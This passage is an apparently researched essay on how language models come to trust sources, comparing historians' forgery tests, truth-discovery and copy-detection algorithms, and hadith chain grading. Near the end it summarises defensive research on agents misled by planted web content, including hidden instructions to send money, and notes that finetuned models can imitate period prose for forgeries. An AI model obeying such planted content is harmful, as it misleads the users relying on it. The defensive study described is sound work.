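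Formal style is different because a model can detect it across a whole document, and it may often have appeared with claims that other texts supported. Technical language could work the same way, which would explain why removing it had some effect.

Another possible reason the authorities made no difference is that, with so many documents in agreement, a respected name could add little. A better test would use far fewer documents, attribute one version of a fact to well-known institutions and a conflicting version to invented ones, then swap the institutions.

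The position of a cue matters too. When Li and colleagues put the newspaper's name at the end of each biography, the model's internal activity no longer separated the more reliable newspapers from the less reliable ones. A model predicts text from left to right, so a name at the end can't help it predict the biography.

### Why a forgery inherits trust

Forgers copy the features readers use to judge a document, and those are often the features a model has learned to associate with reliable text. The bixonimania papers, for example, looked like ordinary medical preprints.

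Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 texts that look like medical preprints, of which 990 report real work and 10 are hoaxes. A model that trusts them all is right in 99% of cases. Learning a feature that separates the hoaxes from the rest would improve its accuracy only slightly, and ten examples provide little evidence for finding one. The model then trusts the hoaxes because they resemble the 990 genuine papers.

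Someone may expose a polished forgery in a forum post full of slang and spelling mistakes. If a model has learned that such posts are usually unreliable, it may learn less from the exposure than from the forgery. The 95% result with random tags shows how a strong cue can outweigh the evidence about which definitions are true.

Forgers and their followers can also create agreement between sources, as believers in the Majestic 12 papers have done. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that "consistent-seeming support" from conspiracy theories could lead models to trust the wrong sources. A model learns separately from each of a hundred retellings of one report, which a historian would count as a single source.

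### When fakes could teach distrust

Exposure to fakes could make a model more suspicious if other training texts contradicted them often enough, just as contrary evidence reversed the preference for newspaper style. Forgeries that nothing contradicts only add to the evidence for their own claims and for the sources they imitate.

The fakes would also need to share a feature that genuine documents usually lack. If a corpus contained enough exposed forgeries in newspaper style, a model might learn to distrust all newspapers. A narrower cue would lead it to distrust fewer genuine documents. For example, many forged government papers might have reached the public as anonymous photographs, with no file number or named owner. If the corpus also contained archivists' reasons for rejecting them, a model could learn to be wary of other papers with the same history, even before anyone had exposed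 them.

Which sources a model learns to trust depends on which texts are most common. Believers may write more about a famous forgery than archivists do, and their accounts may agree with one another. A model could then learn that anonymous leaks are usually genuine. The opposite risk is that a model learns to distrust anonymous papers and might then dismiss an authentic one.

Developers could try to provide better evidence by finetuning a model on a balanced collection of genuine documents, forgeries and independent findings about both. They would need to put information about each document's origin before its text and test the model on forgeries from sources it had never seen. The experiments with tags and invented newspapers suggest that a model could learn from such a collection, but none used real forgeries.

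Even if a model learned which sources to trust, a source's record would help little with a new hoax that resembles honest work. Before anyone exposed the bixonimania hoax, a model could have learned that preprints are less reliable than established medical references. But an unknown doctor reporting a real new disease might also have published a preprint, with the same format and no earlier record. A reader would have had to examine the papers themselves to tell the two apart.

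## The view that models should judge documents as historians do

Historians examine the document itself, comparing it with what its supposed author, office and period could have produced. The strongest argument for having a model do the same is that this method can test a document that nobody has exposed as a forgery and whose source has no track record. Scholars have tried these tests against skilled forgers for centuries, and the tests don't require a list of approved sources.

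A list of trusted sources would have failed with the Donation of Constantine. In it, the Roman emperor Constantine, who ruled in the early fourth century, gives Pope Sylvester and his successors Rome, Italy and the western provinces, along with the imperial palace and crown. An unknown author probably forged it soon after 750. Medieval collections of church law reproduced parts of it, at least ten popes cited it, and almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth. A model that had learned from the texts of that time which sources to trust would have trusted the Donation.

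### Valla's case against the Donation

In 1440 the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla attacked the Donation of Constantine in a treatise that Christopher Coleman translated as *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1922). Many of his arguments concern language. In the document, "satraps" approve the grant alongside the Senate, but satraps were Persian governors, and Valla had never read of a Roman one. The document describes the emperor's diadem as a crown of pure gold and gems, although an ancient diadem was a band of cloth. It also uses a Latin construction that Valla knew from uneducated speakers of his own day.

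He also found an anachronism. Constantine supposedly made the grant within days of his baptism, and in it he places the pope above four other leading bishoprics, including Constantinople. At that date the city was still called Byzantium and had no such rank. Later in the same document, Constantine announces that he intends to build a city there and name it after himself, so a reader can notice the contradiction from the text alone.

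The third group of arguments concerns missing records. If a pope had taken over half the empire, he would have appointed governors and issued coins, and historians would have mentioned it. Valla knew of no such governors or coins, though he owned coins that Constantine and later emperors had issued. The historian Eutropius, who lived through the period, wrote that Rome had never given up territory before a peace with Persia a generation after Constantine. The Donation's heading cited a life of Sylvester as its source, but the many copies of that life that Valla had seen didn't contain the grant.

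Missing records count against a document only if such records would probably have been made and would have survived. The coins and histories meet that condition. Some of Valla's other arguments are much weaker, such as his view that Constantine would have had such an important grant engraved in bronze or marble. He also relied on a forged letter attributed to Sylvester's predecessor, which came from the same ninth-century collection that made the Donation widely known. An article at New Advent, a Catholic reference site, concludes that he was right but that the methods of such early critics were often "crude and inconclusive".

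Valla also had a motive, since he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who was then in conflict with the pope over Italian territory. His conclusion has lasted because other scholars could check each argument separately and discard the bad ones. Coleman adds that Nicholas of Cusa had addressed some of the same issues about seven years earlier, in some respects better.

The Donation's vocabulary, which had ruled out Constantine's secretaries as its writers, also helped later scholars identify who probably wrote it. Several of its odd words and phrases, including "satraps", match the usage of the papal writing office in the 750s and 760s, especially under Pope Paul I.

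### Mabillon and the habits of an office

Valla compared the Donation with his general knowledge of the ancient world. Historians can make a closer comparison with other documents from the same office and period. Diplomatics, the study of the forms of official documents, grew out of a dispute about whether such comparisons could show that a group of old charters (formal written grants of land or rights) was genuine.

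In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroek published rules for separating genuine charters from false ones. He challenged about forty from the abbey of Saint-Denis, near Paris. According to History of Information, a website on the history of media, he proved that one supposedly issued by King Dagobert in 646 was a forgery. But he also proposed a general rule that the older a charter appears to be, the more suspect it is.

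The Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon answered him in *De re diplomatica* (1681). Skemer (1989) recounts in *Diplomatics and Archives* that Mabillon spent six years studying early charters at Saint-Denis and in other Benedictine archives across France. He compared their handwriting, language, punctuation, set phrases, signatures, parchment, ink, seals and dates.

The comparison showed that there is no universal list of marks that a genuine charter must have. As Gallo (2024) explains in *Diplomatics*, offices in different places and periods produced documents differently. An unusual spelling is evidence of forgery only if it was unusual for the office that supposedly issued the charter. Papenbroek's rule about age indicates at most how common forgeries are among old charters, and applying it alone would mean rejecting genuine ones too.

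This method needs documents already known to be genuine, which could make it circular. Mabillon reduced the problem by using many archives, since a forger at one abbey could hardly have planted the same habits in charters held by all the others. He was also defending his own order's property, so it matters that his opponent, Papenbroek, accepted the refutation.

Much of this comparison can be done from a transcript. Gallo divides a medieval document into an opening that names the issuer and recipient, a main text that sets out the decision and any penalties, and a close with the signatures and date. A charter with the wrong opening formula for its office is suspect even in a plain text file. The National Archives applied the same principle when it compared the secrecy marking on the Cutler memo, one of the Majestic 12 papers, with the markings in use in 1954. Skemer argued in 1989 that archivists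 could develop similar tests for modern and electronic records.

### The order of the questions

Two French historians, Langlois and Seignobos (1898), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, arranged such tests into a sequence. Simplified, it consists of six questions:

1. Is this the text that the author wrote, or have copyists changed it?
2. Who wrote it, where and when?
3. Which parts did the author take from earlier documents?
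4. What did the author mean?
5. Did the author believe it?
6. Was the author in a position to know?

The first three questions belong to external criticism and the last three to internal criticism. The order matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. A reader has to find out who wrote a document before judging whether the author was in a position to know something. For example, it is a mistake to start by asking whether Constantine was sincere in the Donation, because he did not write it.

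A name on a document is only a starting point for working out who wrote it. Langlois and Seignobos describe how the forger Vrain-Lucas offered a collector letters supposedly signed by Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and the collector accepted them. They recommend applying the same tests to a signed document as to an unsigned one.

If a document passes external criticism, its contents still need examination. Langlois and Seignobos warn that people hear the word "authentic" and stop asking whether the contents are true. They also reject sorting authors into reliable and unreliable and then believing everything the reliable ones wrote. An author may lie in one statement and report accurately in the next, so Langlois and Seignobos judge each statement separately rather than rely on a general level of trust in the source.

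An author's interests are one reason to doubt a statement. A statement deserves more confidence if it harms the author's case, if the first readers could easily have checked it, or if it is an incidental detail that the author had no reason to change. Forgeries contain true details too, because "a narrative, even a false one, cannot be composed exclusively of falsehoods". This is why the Majestic 12 papers mention a real Air Force project. Such details reflect what was known when the forger was writing, which may be long after the date on the document.

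Langlois and Seignobos give no weight to a sincere tone or to precise detail, since a liar can supply both. Li and colleagues found that models favour formal, correctly spelled writing, which a forger can imitate just as easily.

### How comparison exposed the Protocols

Sometimes the third question, about an author's sources, settles the matter, as it did in Philip Graves's articles on the Protocols of the Elders of Zion, collected in The Times' *The Truth About "The Protocols"* (1921). A Russian refugee in Constantinople had bought some old books from a former officer of the tsar's political police, and he noticed that a passage in one, which had lost its title page, resembled the Protocols. The book was Maurice Joly's satire, in which the ghost of Machiavelli defends the methods of Napoleon III against the ghost of Montesquieu.

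Joly's Machiavelli compares his control of the press to the many arms of the Hindu god Vishnu, and the supposed Jewish leaders in the Protocols make the same comparison. Both texts explain that a government borrowing at 5% will have paid the whole sum in interest after 20 years, twice the sum after 40 and three times the sum after 60, and will still owe the original debt. Graves counted about fifty paragraphs that paraphrase Joly, and the first nineteen Protocols follow roughly the order of his first seventeen dialogues.

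Fifty parallels in much the same order are hard to explain as coincidence, though a single one would prove little. Graves admitted, for example, that a defender might call it a coincidence that both texts mention the Roman dictator Sulla. Resemblance alone doesn't show which text came first, or whether both authors copied a third, but the dates show that Joly didn't copy the Protocols. The preface to his book is dated 1864, the British Museum had a copy of the 1865 edition, and the Protocols appeared almost forty years later.

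The provenance was also poor. Sergei Nilus, who published the Protocols in Russia in 1905, gave three accounts of their origin. In one, a woman stole them from a leading Freemason. In another, a friend of his found them in the safes of a Zionist society in France. In the third, they were notes of a plan that Theodor Herzl presented to the Zionist congress in Basel in 1897.

Graves had much stronger evidence that the forger copied Joly's satire than he had about who the forger was. The Times blamed the Russian secret police because of their motive and the book's history, and Graves called his account of how the satire reached Russia "only a theory". Later investigators found that the forger had also drawn on a chapter of Hermann Goedsche's 1868 novel *Biarritz*, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum.

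Graves's discovery depended on a chance purchase, but a developer could have software search a large library for copied passages. This may be the historical test that best suits language models because it needs only the texts, though the library must contain the work that was copied.

### What a failed test does to a claim

Langlois and Seignobos wrote that criticism "only yields probabilities", but they gave no rule for combining them. The odds formula used earlier for the Majestic 12 papers is one such rule.

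Suppose that a supposed leak has a 20% chance of being authentic, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An expert then finds an anachronism of a kind that occurs in 1% of authentic papers, perhaps through a typist's error, and in 30% of forged ones. The odds become

0.25 × 0.01 / 0.30 ≈ 0.0083

The chance that the paper is authentic has fallen from 20% to about 0.8%.

The chance that its contents are true falls much less. Suppose the paper reports a secret meeting. Without the paper, a reader would give the meeting a 5% chance of having taken place. If the paper is authentic, the chance is 90%. If it is forged, and the forger knew nothing about the matter, the chance is still 5%. Then

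P(claim) = P(authentic) × 0.90 + P(forged) × 0.05

Before the anachronism came to light, the claim's probability was 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 22%. Afterwards it is 0.008 × 0.90 + 0.992 × 0.05, or about 6%. Exposing the forgery returns the claim almost to its background probability but does not refute it. A model that learns a paper is fake should therefore judge each claim in it on the other evidence. There are good records of Project Grudge, but almost no other evidence for alien bodies.

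The 5% figure for a forged paper depends on the forger. If the forger invented a meeting knowing that it never happened, the paper makes that meeting less likely than before. Facts that a forger takes from the newspapers to surround a lie do not become less likely.

Finding no anachronism is much weaker evidence than finding one, because most forgeries in this example also pass the expert's check. The ratio for a pass is 0.99 / 0.70, which raises the chance that the paper is authentic only from 20% to 26%. A pass becomes weaker evidence as forgers take more care, so a model shouldn't call a document authentic merely because it found nothing wrong.

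### Counting witnesses

Several reports can make a claim very probable, but only if they are independent. Suppose that each of ten reports is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. If their authors worked independently, the ratios multiply:

3 × 3 × … × 3 (ten times) = 3¹⁰ = 59,049

A claim that began with a 5% probability would then be almost certain. If nine of the authors merely copied the tenth, the ratio stays at 3 to 1 and the probability rises only to about 14%.

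Langlois and Seignobos count manuscripts copied from the same source as a single witness. Suppose eighteen copies of a lost text have one wording and two have another. If seventeen of the eighteen were copied from the eighteenth, the majority wording has only one witness. Likewise, three chroniclers who agree about an event count as one if two of them copied the third. Muslim scholars of hadith (reports about Muhammad) traced such dependence through the isnad, the named chain of people who had passed a report on.

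When no such chain exists, shared mistakes can reveal copying, because independent scribes are unlikely to make the same errors in the same places. Very close agreement is also suspicious, because two people who saw the same event will choose different details and describe them in a different order. Langlois and Seignobos therefore find agreement more convincing when two otherwise different accounts coincide on a few points.

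They also hold that historians should not treat reports as independent until they have shown it. A calculation supports this strict rule. Suppose that an author would report the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, which again gives a ratio of 3 to 1. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that all ten reports go back to a single author. The combined ratio is then

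(0.99 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.6) / (0.99 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.2) ≈ 6

With a 1% suspicion of copying, the evidence favors the claim by about 6 to 1 instead of about 59,000 to 1. Ten independent authors would almost never make the same false report, so if the claim is false, copying is by far the most likely reason the reports agree.

Ordinary training makes no such allowance for copying, so a model learns from every retelling of the Majestic 12 story.

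### Disputed starting points

The calculation needs a starting probability, and people may disagree about it. The table shows the effect of the same test on three readers.

| Chance of authenticity before the test | After an anachronism | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 90% | 23% | 93% |

The reader who began at 90% still gives the paper almost a one in four chance of being genuine. A second, unrelated anachronism of the same kind would lower this to about 1%, so enough independent evidence overcomes most differences in starting point. This holds only if the faults are unrelated. If a later copyist modernised the whole text, two modern words have the same cause and count as one fault.

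Disagreement about the strength of the evidence is harder to resolve. Nine days after the last of Graves's articles, a reader called the discovery "most interesting" in a letter to The Spectator, *The "Protocols"* (1921), but insisted that "it explains nothing". The reader argued that the Protocols were obviously a compilation and that borrowed passages were therefore to be expected. In the formula, this makes the copying about as likely in an authentic document as in a forged one, so finding more parallels could not change the reader's mind.

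Proponents reply that the reader has changed the hypothesis. Nilus presented the Protocols as a record of secret meetings, and real minutes would hardly reproduce fifty paragraphs of Joly's French satire. Someone who now supposes that the conspirators compiled their plan from the satire must give that new story its own starting probability, which is very low. A model could guard against changing the hypothesis to save it by estimating how likely each kind of fault would be in an authentic document before it looks for faults.

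### When experts disagree

Trained critics have also reached opposite conclusions from the same documents. Papenbroek conceded to Mabillon, but other Jesuits kept objecting, and Mabillon published a further defence in 1704. Langlois and Seignobos list genuine works that overconfident critics declared spurious, including the papal decree *Unam Sanctam*.

Scholars can agree that a document is forged and still disagree about what its author meant by it. No serious scholar now thinks that Constantine issued the Donation, but the subtitle of Fried's *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (2007) describes it as a fiction that later readers misinterpreted. If that is right, its author may not have meant it to support the legal claims that popes later based on it. A model that answered only "forged" would leave out this dispute.

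Gallo points out that the labels "authentic" and "inauthentic" are often hard to apply, because archives hold honest copies with mistakes, deliberate medieval counterfeits, faithful modern copies and modern fakes. A model would therefore need to state which parts of a text are in doubt and why.

### What a model can't see in a text

Many of Mabillon's tests require the document itself, because a typed copy of a charter doesn't preserve the ink, parchment, seals or handwriting. Training text usually contains only the words. A model that can examine images could check the script and layout from a good scan, but it could not analyse the ink.

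Other evidence exists only in the archive. Gallo explains that archivists keep documents in the order in which they accumulated because each one helps readers understand those beside it. The Cutler memo lacks the register number that other papers in its series have, and nobody could discover this from the memo's text alone. A model would need the archive's catalogue or an archivist's report.

Arguments from missing records are especially risky for a model. Valla could reason from the absence of papal coins because so many imperial coins had survived. A training corpus is a filtered sample of the web, and a name may be missing from it only because nobody has put the relevant records online. A search for "bixonimania" in early 2024 would have found no medical literature, but the same would have been true of a real disease that a doctor had just described. A search for the authors' university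 would have been more useful, because a real university leaves traces long before one of its doctors publishes a discovery.

Plain text still preserves much of the evidence that mattered in these cases, including the satraps, the premature mention of Constantinople and the passages from Joly. The greater difficulty is that a historian asks these questions before accepting a document, whereas pretraining changes a model's weights without any such check. A model can apply the tests to a document that a user pastes in, but someone has to test its training texts beforehand or teach it to question what it has already learned.

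## Turning historians' methods into procedures for models

Researchers have already turned several of the historians' tests into software that can estimate when a passage was written, find sources that copied one another, grade the steps through which a claim passed, and gather evidence about a publisher. They built most of these programs for other purposes, such as web search, and none of the experiments below used a historical forgery. The programs tend to be more useful for checking a single suspicious document than a whole training corpus.

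### Checking dates

Valla noticed that the Donation of Constantine gives Constantinople a rank the city did not yet have. A model can repeat this kind of check if it knows the relevant dates and compares them. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested this with US presidents. They kept only the presidents whose dates a model could give correctly, then asked the model whether statements about presidents and events were chronologically possible. The models answered over 90% of the basic questions correctly but made more mistakes when the answer depended on the overlapping lifetimes of several people.

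Sorting events by date was harder. GPT-4.1 put five twentieth-century events in the right order in 45% of trials, and it never sorted twenty correctly. GPT-5 made no sorting mistakes at any list length when the researchers let it reason for longer. A current reasoning model should therefore be able to notice that the Donation contradicts itself about Constantinople. But it would need a record of Robert Cutler's travels to discover that he was abroad on the date of his memo.

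Wording is harder to check than dates, because a phrase can be wrong for a period even if every word in it is old. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. An 1888 textbook states that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". When asked for the cause, a modern model called the heartbeat the "primary driver" of blood flow. Writers rarely used that phrase before 1960, but few readers would notice the error.

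The researchers therefore trained a small language model to estimate a passage's date from its style. It learned from 66,000 passages, 2,000 from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s. For a new passage, it gives a probability for each of 36 ten-year periods. On passages from 1831 to 1930, its typical error was 16.7 years, by a measure that also penalises vague estimates.

If the program dates a supposed 1880 passage to 1907, this means little unless we know how it dates real passages from 1880. The researchers therefore compared each passage with genuine ones of similar length from within ten years of the claimed date, and calculated how unusual the program's dating error was. Mabillon applied the same principle when he compared charters with others from the same office and period.

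A dating method with an error of 17 years is precise enough to expose the Donation, written more than four centuries after Constantine. It would be less useful against the Majestic 12 papers, forged perhaps 15 to 40 years after the dates on them, and useless against a forgery written soon after its claimed date.

### When a machine imitates the period

A forger can now use a language model to imitate the style of a period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) finetuned a small version of GPT-4o on about 2,000 examples of prose from 1905–14. A program that estimates when a text was written placed the model's prose in almost the same years as genuine prose. Finetuning on about 200 passages for a further test cost $29.50.

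Newer models need only instructions to match the style of a requested date, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 out of 100 for this in the *Chronologic* tests. A second program that looks for signs of machine writing was right about 88% of the time on new passages and 90% on passages from models it had not seen in training. But a finetuned GPT-4.1 scored 88 out of 100 on its authenticity test, compared with 12 for the ordinary version. Underwood and colleagues advise giving this measure little weight because finetuning can easily improve the score. The program also learned to recognise machine writing, so it might miss a human forger.

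Experts did better when they could compare passages. In the 2025 study, experts who judged single passages found the task hard and often had to do extra research. The researchers then showed other experts four answers to the same question and asked them to pick the genuine one. They chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and picked the finetuned model's answer 30% of the time.

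Models can make such comparisons too. The 2026 study showed each model its own low-scoring answers, each alongside the genuine passage. Reasoning models chose the genuine passage in 71% to 84% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A model examining a suspicious memo would therefore probably do better with several genuine memos from the same office in its context. It would still lack these models' advantage of knowing that exactly one of the two passages was real.

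### Estimating truth and reliability together

Langlois and Seignobos ask whether an author was in a position to know something. A program can approximate this by checking how often the author's other claims are right, but that requires a way to tell which claims are true. If the program infers this from the sources themselves, the problem becomes circular, because it has to use the reliability of the sources to judge whether a claim is probably true.

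Truth-discovery algorithms solve for both at once. Yin, Han and Yu introduced an early one, TruthFinder, in 2008. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, describe a basic version with four steps:

1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Calculate how probable each competing claim is, giving more weight to the more accurate sources.
3. Set each source's new accuracy to the average probability of its claims.
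4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In this model, a source with accuracy A gives the right answer with probability A and otherwise picks one of n wrong answers at random. The weight of its vote is then

weight = ln [nA / (1 − A)]

Suppose that an event has 10 possible wrong dates. Two sources that are right 90% of the time give one date, and three that are right half the time agree on another. The two good sources have a combined weight of 9.0 and the three poor ones 6.9, so the minority date is about eight times as probable as the other.

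Dong and colleagues at Google applied a more elaborate version to 2.8 billion statements that software had extracted from over two billion web pages. The software made far more mistakes than the pages did, so the researchers estimated its errors separately. Otherwise, a reliable site could have scored badly because the software misread it.

"Knowledge-Based Trust" reports a manual check of 100 websites with high scores for factual accuracy, 85 of which were judged trustworthy. Most of the others failed because the extracted facts were trivial. Only 20 of the 85 ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links. Of 15 gossip sites, nearly all were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all were in the bottom half for accuracy. A developer could use such accuracy scores to find reliable sources that measures of popularity miss.

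The method can score a source only if other sources address the same facts. A forged memo about a secret committee makes claims that no reliable source mentions, so the algorithm would have little to compare them with. The researchers could extract at least five facts from each of only 119 million pages, under 6% of the total. They also got better results when they set the starting values from Freebase, an existing database of facts.

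### How copies defeat the algorithm

Truth discovery assumes that sources work independently. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) shows what happens when they don't, using an example in which five sources report where five computer scientists work. Source A is always right, B makes its own mistakes, D copies C exactly, and E copies C with one change.

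| Scientist | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suciu | Washington | Microsoft | Washington | Washington | Wisconsin |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |
| Balazinska | Washington | Washington | Washington | Washington | Washington |
| Dalvi | Yahoo | Yahoo | Washington | Washington | Washington |
| Dong | AT&T | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

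With only A, B and C, a majority vote finds the right employer for four of the five scientists and ties on the fifth. Adding the two copies makes the vote wrong about three of the scientists.

The four-step algorithm would make this worse. After one round, it would rate C as about 99% accurate, although C is right about only two of the five. It would rate A, which is right about all five, as about 41% accurate. In the next round, C and its copies would have even more weight. If the algorithm then used these scores on other subjects, it would give C extra weight there too. A group of websites that repeat the same forgery could gain influence in the same way.

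Programs can detect copying the way manuscript editors do, by looking for shared mistakes. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), the probability that two sources are independent is 0.004% for a pair that shares false values, but 79% for a pair that shares four true ones.

Berti-Equille and colleagues suggest working out who copied whom by comparing the quality of the claims two sources share with the quality of each source's other claims. If a source is much more accurate in the shared part than elsewhere, it probably copied that part. A program can then ignore the copied claims and still count the rest. In listings from 876 online bookshops, the researchers found 471 pairs of shops that were very likely to depend on one another.

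This creates another circle, because a program has to identify false claims to detect copying, and has to detect copying to identify false claims. Algorithms deal with this by estimating both repeatedly, as they do with accuracy. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) reports that copying is harder to handle when it passes through intermediaries or when several sites copy the same original. Dong and colleagues left copy detection out of their web-scale system because nobody had made it work for billions of sources.

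For an invented subject, a program can look for details that two authors would be unlikely to come up with independently. A page that gives the same prevalence as the first bixonimania preprint, 1 in 90,000, almost certainly got it from there, directly or indirectly. A program could therefore count the two as one source, even without information that the disease was fake.

### Finding the earliest copy

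Philip Graves exposed the Protocols by finding an older book with the same passages. Software can search a training corpus for shared passages using a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. This sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to one another, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. For a trillion positions, this takes about 40 comparisons.

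Liu, Min and colleagues released a public tool of this kind, Infini-gram, in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI built it into OLMoTrace (2025), which finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. A developer could use such an index to list every copy of a suspicious passage and, if the pages have dates, sort the copies by age, though neither tool determines whether a passage is authentic.

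The oldest copy in the corpus may not be the original. Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that an independent source may look like a copier because it was slow to publish. A crawler may also reach a copy years before the original, and a forger can put a false date on a page. A conclusion about which text came first is therefore strongest when an outside record fixes the date, as the British Museum's copy did for Joly's satire.

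Exact search would also have missed the link between Joly and the Protocols, because one is in French and the other is a Russian paraphrase. A program can convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for sentences with similar lists. This method finds paraphrases but makes more mistakes than exact search. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) used it to match two versions of Wikipedia, and only 65% of a small sample of matches clearly stated the same fact. A person or a stronger model would have to check the matches.

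### Grading the chain of transmission

These methods use the texts themselves to infer how a claim spread. Muslim scholars of hadith, the reports of what Muhammad had said and done, had another kind of evidence, because each report came with an isnad naming the people who had passed it on. The reports multiplied after Muhammad's death in 632, and some were invented. Scholars developed rules for deciding which to accept. Raja summarises these rules as follows.

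Hadith scholars graded every transmitter on honesty and precision, and revised the grades when new evidence appeared. A person could be reliable on law and unreliable on history. One weak transmitter, or a gap between two transmitters, limited the grade of the whole chain. Supporting chains could raise a report's grade only if they were independent, so scholars gave less weight to agreement between chains that passed through the same person.

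Scholars judged the content separately from the chain of transmission, since a report with a perfect chain could still contain a hidden defect. They classified reports as sound, good, weak or fabricated, and left the hardest cases to experts.

Modern historians disagree about how well these methods worked. In 1950 Joseph Schacht argued that many legal reports originated long after Muhammad, and that jurists had extended the chains backwards to give their doctrines more authority. G. H. A. Juynboll looked for the transmitter where a report's chains converge, and often treated that person as having put the report into circulation. On this view, a critic who grades the earlier names in a chain may be grading people who never passed on the report.

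Harald Motzki defended a more optimistic position by comparing the chains with the wording. If versions that share part of a chain also share unusual wording, people probably did pass the report along that route. A historian can then date the report at least as far back as the person at whom the routes meet. Motzki used this method to trace some reports to the first century of Islam. The comparison resembles grouping manuscripts by their shared mistakes, and software could do much of the matching.

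In *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models*, Haque and Islam (2026) report that programs have become good at separating a report's chain of transmitters from its content. Identifying which person a name refers to is still difficult, even for larger models. Researchers have tested most systems on a few well-edited collections, so the results may not hold for obscure ones. Haque and Islam conclude that experts still need to supervise the work.

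### Applying the rules to AI agents

Raja applies the hadith rules to claims that pass between AI agents. In such a system, one program may extract text from a page, a model may summarise it, and another model may use the summary to answer a question. Each can introduce errors. Raja's system records every step and grades each program or model as a transmitter, separately for each subject. It then combines the grade of the chain with a check of the content:

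| Chain | Content agrees with other claims | Content contradicts them | Content can't be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all steps reliable | Use | Send to a person | Use with a caveat |
| Complete, a step ungraded or middling | Use with a caveat | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| A weak step or a gap | Hold until another chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| A rejected step | Reject | Reject | Reject |

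Raja treats a contradiction from a reliable chain as the most informative case. One of the claims may be wrong, or both may be true under different conditions, and a person should find out which. In an earlier trial on physics textbooks, a prototype found 19 contradictions, and both claims were true in all of them. For example, the formula for momentum is different for a photon than for an ordinary moving object.

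To test the system, Raja extracted 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and damaged some of them by swapping digits, reversing signs or removing the word "not". Four simulated transmitters damaged 1%, 2%, 15% and 18% of the claims they handled. Raja used 30% of the claims to grade the transmitters and the rest to test the decisions.

The system quarantined all 4,057 test claims that had passed through a rejected transmitter, 29% of the total, and recorded the reason for each decision. This confirms that the software follows the rule. But the rejected transmitter damaged only 15% of its claims, so the rule must have quarantined mostly correct ones.

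The system also correctly graded three of the four transmitters from audits of their claims, but it never graded the fourth, which damaged the most claims. Raja explains that this transmitter was too rare in the grading data, and that grading each subject separately left even less evidence for each grade. But Raja also reports assigning transmitters uniformly at random, which fits poorly with this explanation. Still, a source that appears only occasionally, as most forgers do, may never build up a bad record.

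Raja couldn't establish whether the system was better than relying on a model's stated confidence. The system used only 4.8% of the claims, none of them damaged. The confidence-based method had error rates of 15–16% when it used between 20% and 90% of the claims, so the two methods were never compared at the same share of claims used. The confidence scores were also artificial. Raja calculated them from the claims' wording before damaging the claims, so they could hardly reveal the damage.

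The main obstacle was the content check, which measured word overlap and was inconclusive for most claims. Under the rules, those claims went to review instead of being used. A current language model would probably do better, but Raja did not test one.

The chain in such a system is harder to invent than an isnad because software can record each step as it happens, but the chain begins only when a program collects the page. For the Majestic 12 papers, the record would start with a website, not with whoever mailed the undeveloped film in 1984. Developers could still use the record to trace later damage. If a program extracted only the typed words from the FBI's copies and lost the handwritten "bogus", they could identify that program and process the scans again.

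### Finding out who is speaking

When a document has no recorded chain, a model can investigate its publisher. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, proposes this defence for AI agents that search the web. Developers had concentrated on instructions hidden in web pages, such as an order to send money. Schlichtkrull points out that a filter for instructions won't detect ordinary false statements, such as a false promise of a refund, which can also mislead an agent.

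The proposed defence has five steps. The agent first decides which claims are worth checking, since checking them all would be slow. It then looks for evidence about those claims, investigates the source, decides what to believe, and explains the decision to the user.

*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) defines the relevant facts in investigating a source as those that could change how much a reader trusts it relative to other sources. Examples include who founded, runs and funds it, who its intended audience is, what political positions it has taken, and what fact-checkers concluded about its earlier claims. Some evidence applies only to one subject, such as evidence that an outlet is unreliable about health care.

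*MEDIAREF* (2026) describes how software can write such a background check. A language model drafts a description of the outlet, and the software runs targeted searches. Another model extracts relevant passages from the results, which can then be used to correct the draft. The finished check links to the evidence so that readers can examine it, since the draft may repeat false claims that the model learned in training.

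Schlichtkrull tested whether such information helps. In 60 invented scenarios, a search returned a misleading document, and 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, decided whether to include it in a summary for the user. Without this information, they included the document in 62% to 98% of cases. A sentence refuting the document lowered the rate considerably, and a warning about its source lowered it further for every model. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 90% to 45% with the refutation, 25% with the warning and 7% with both.

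This shows that models can use good evidence about a source, but not that they can find it, because Schlichtkrull supplied both the refutations and the warnings. The test also contained only misleading documents, so a model that rejected anything with a warning attached would have scored perfectly, even if it would also reject honest documents that came with false warnings.

An investigation may also find misleading evidence, because attackers can plant supporting pages. Schlichtkrull notes that the best fact-checking systems of the time judged only 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. Existing fact-checks are very effective against old falsehoods that return, such as the Protocols, but no one has yet checked a new hoax. A background check on Preprints.org would not have exposed bixonimania, because the server is legitimate. An agent would have had to check the authors and their university.

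### From one document to a whole corpus

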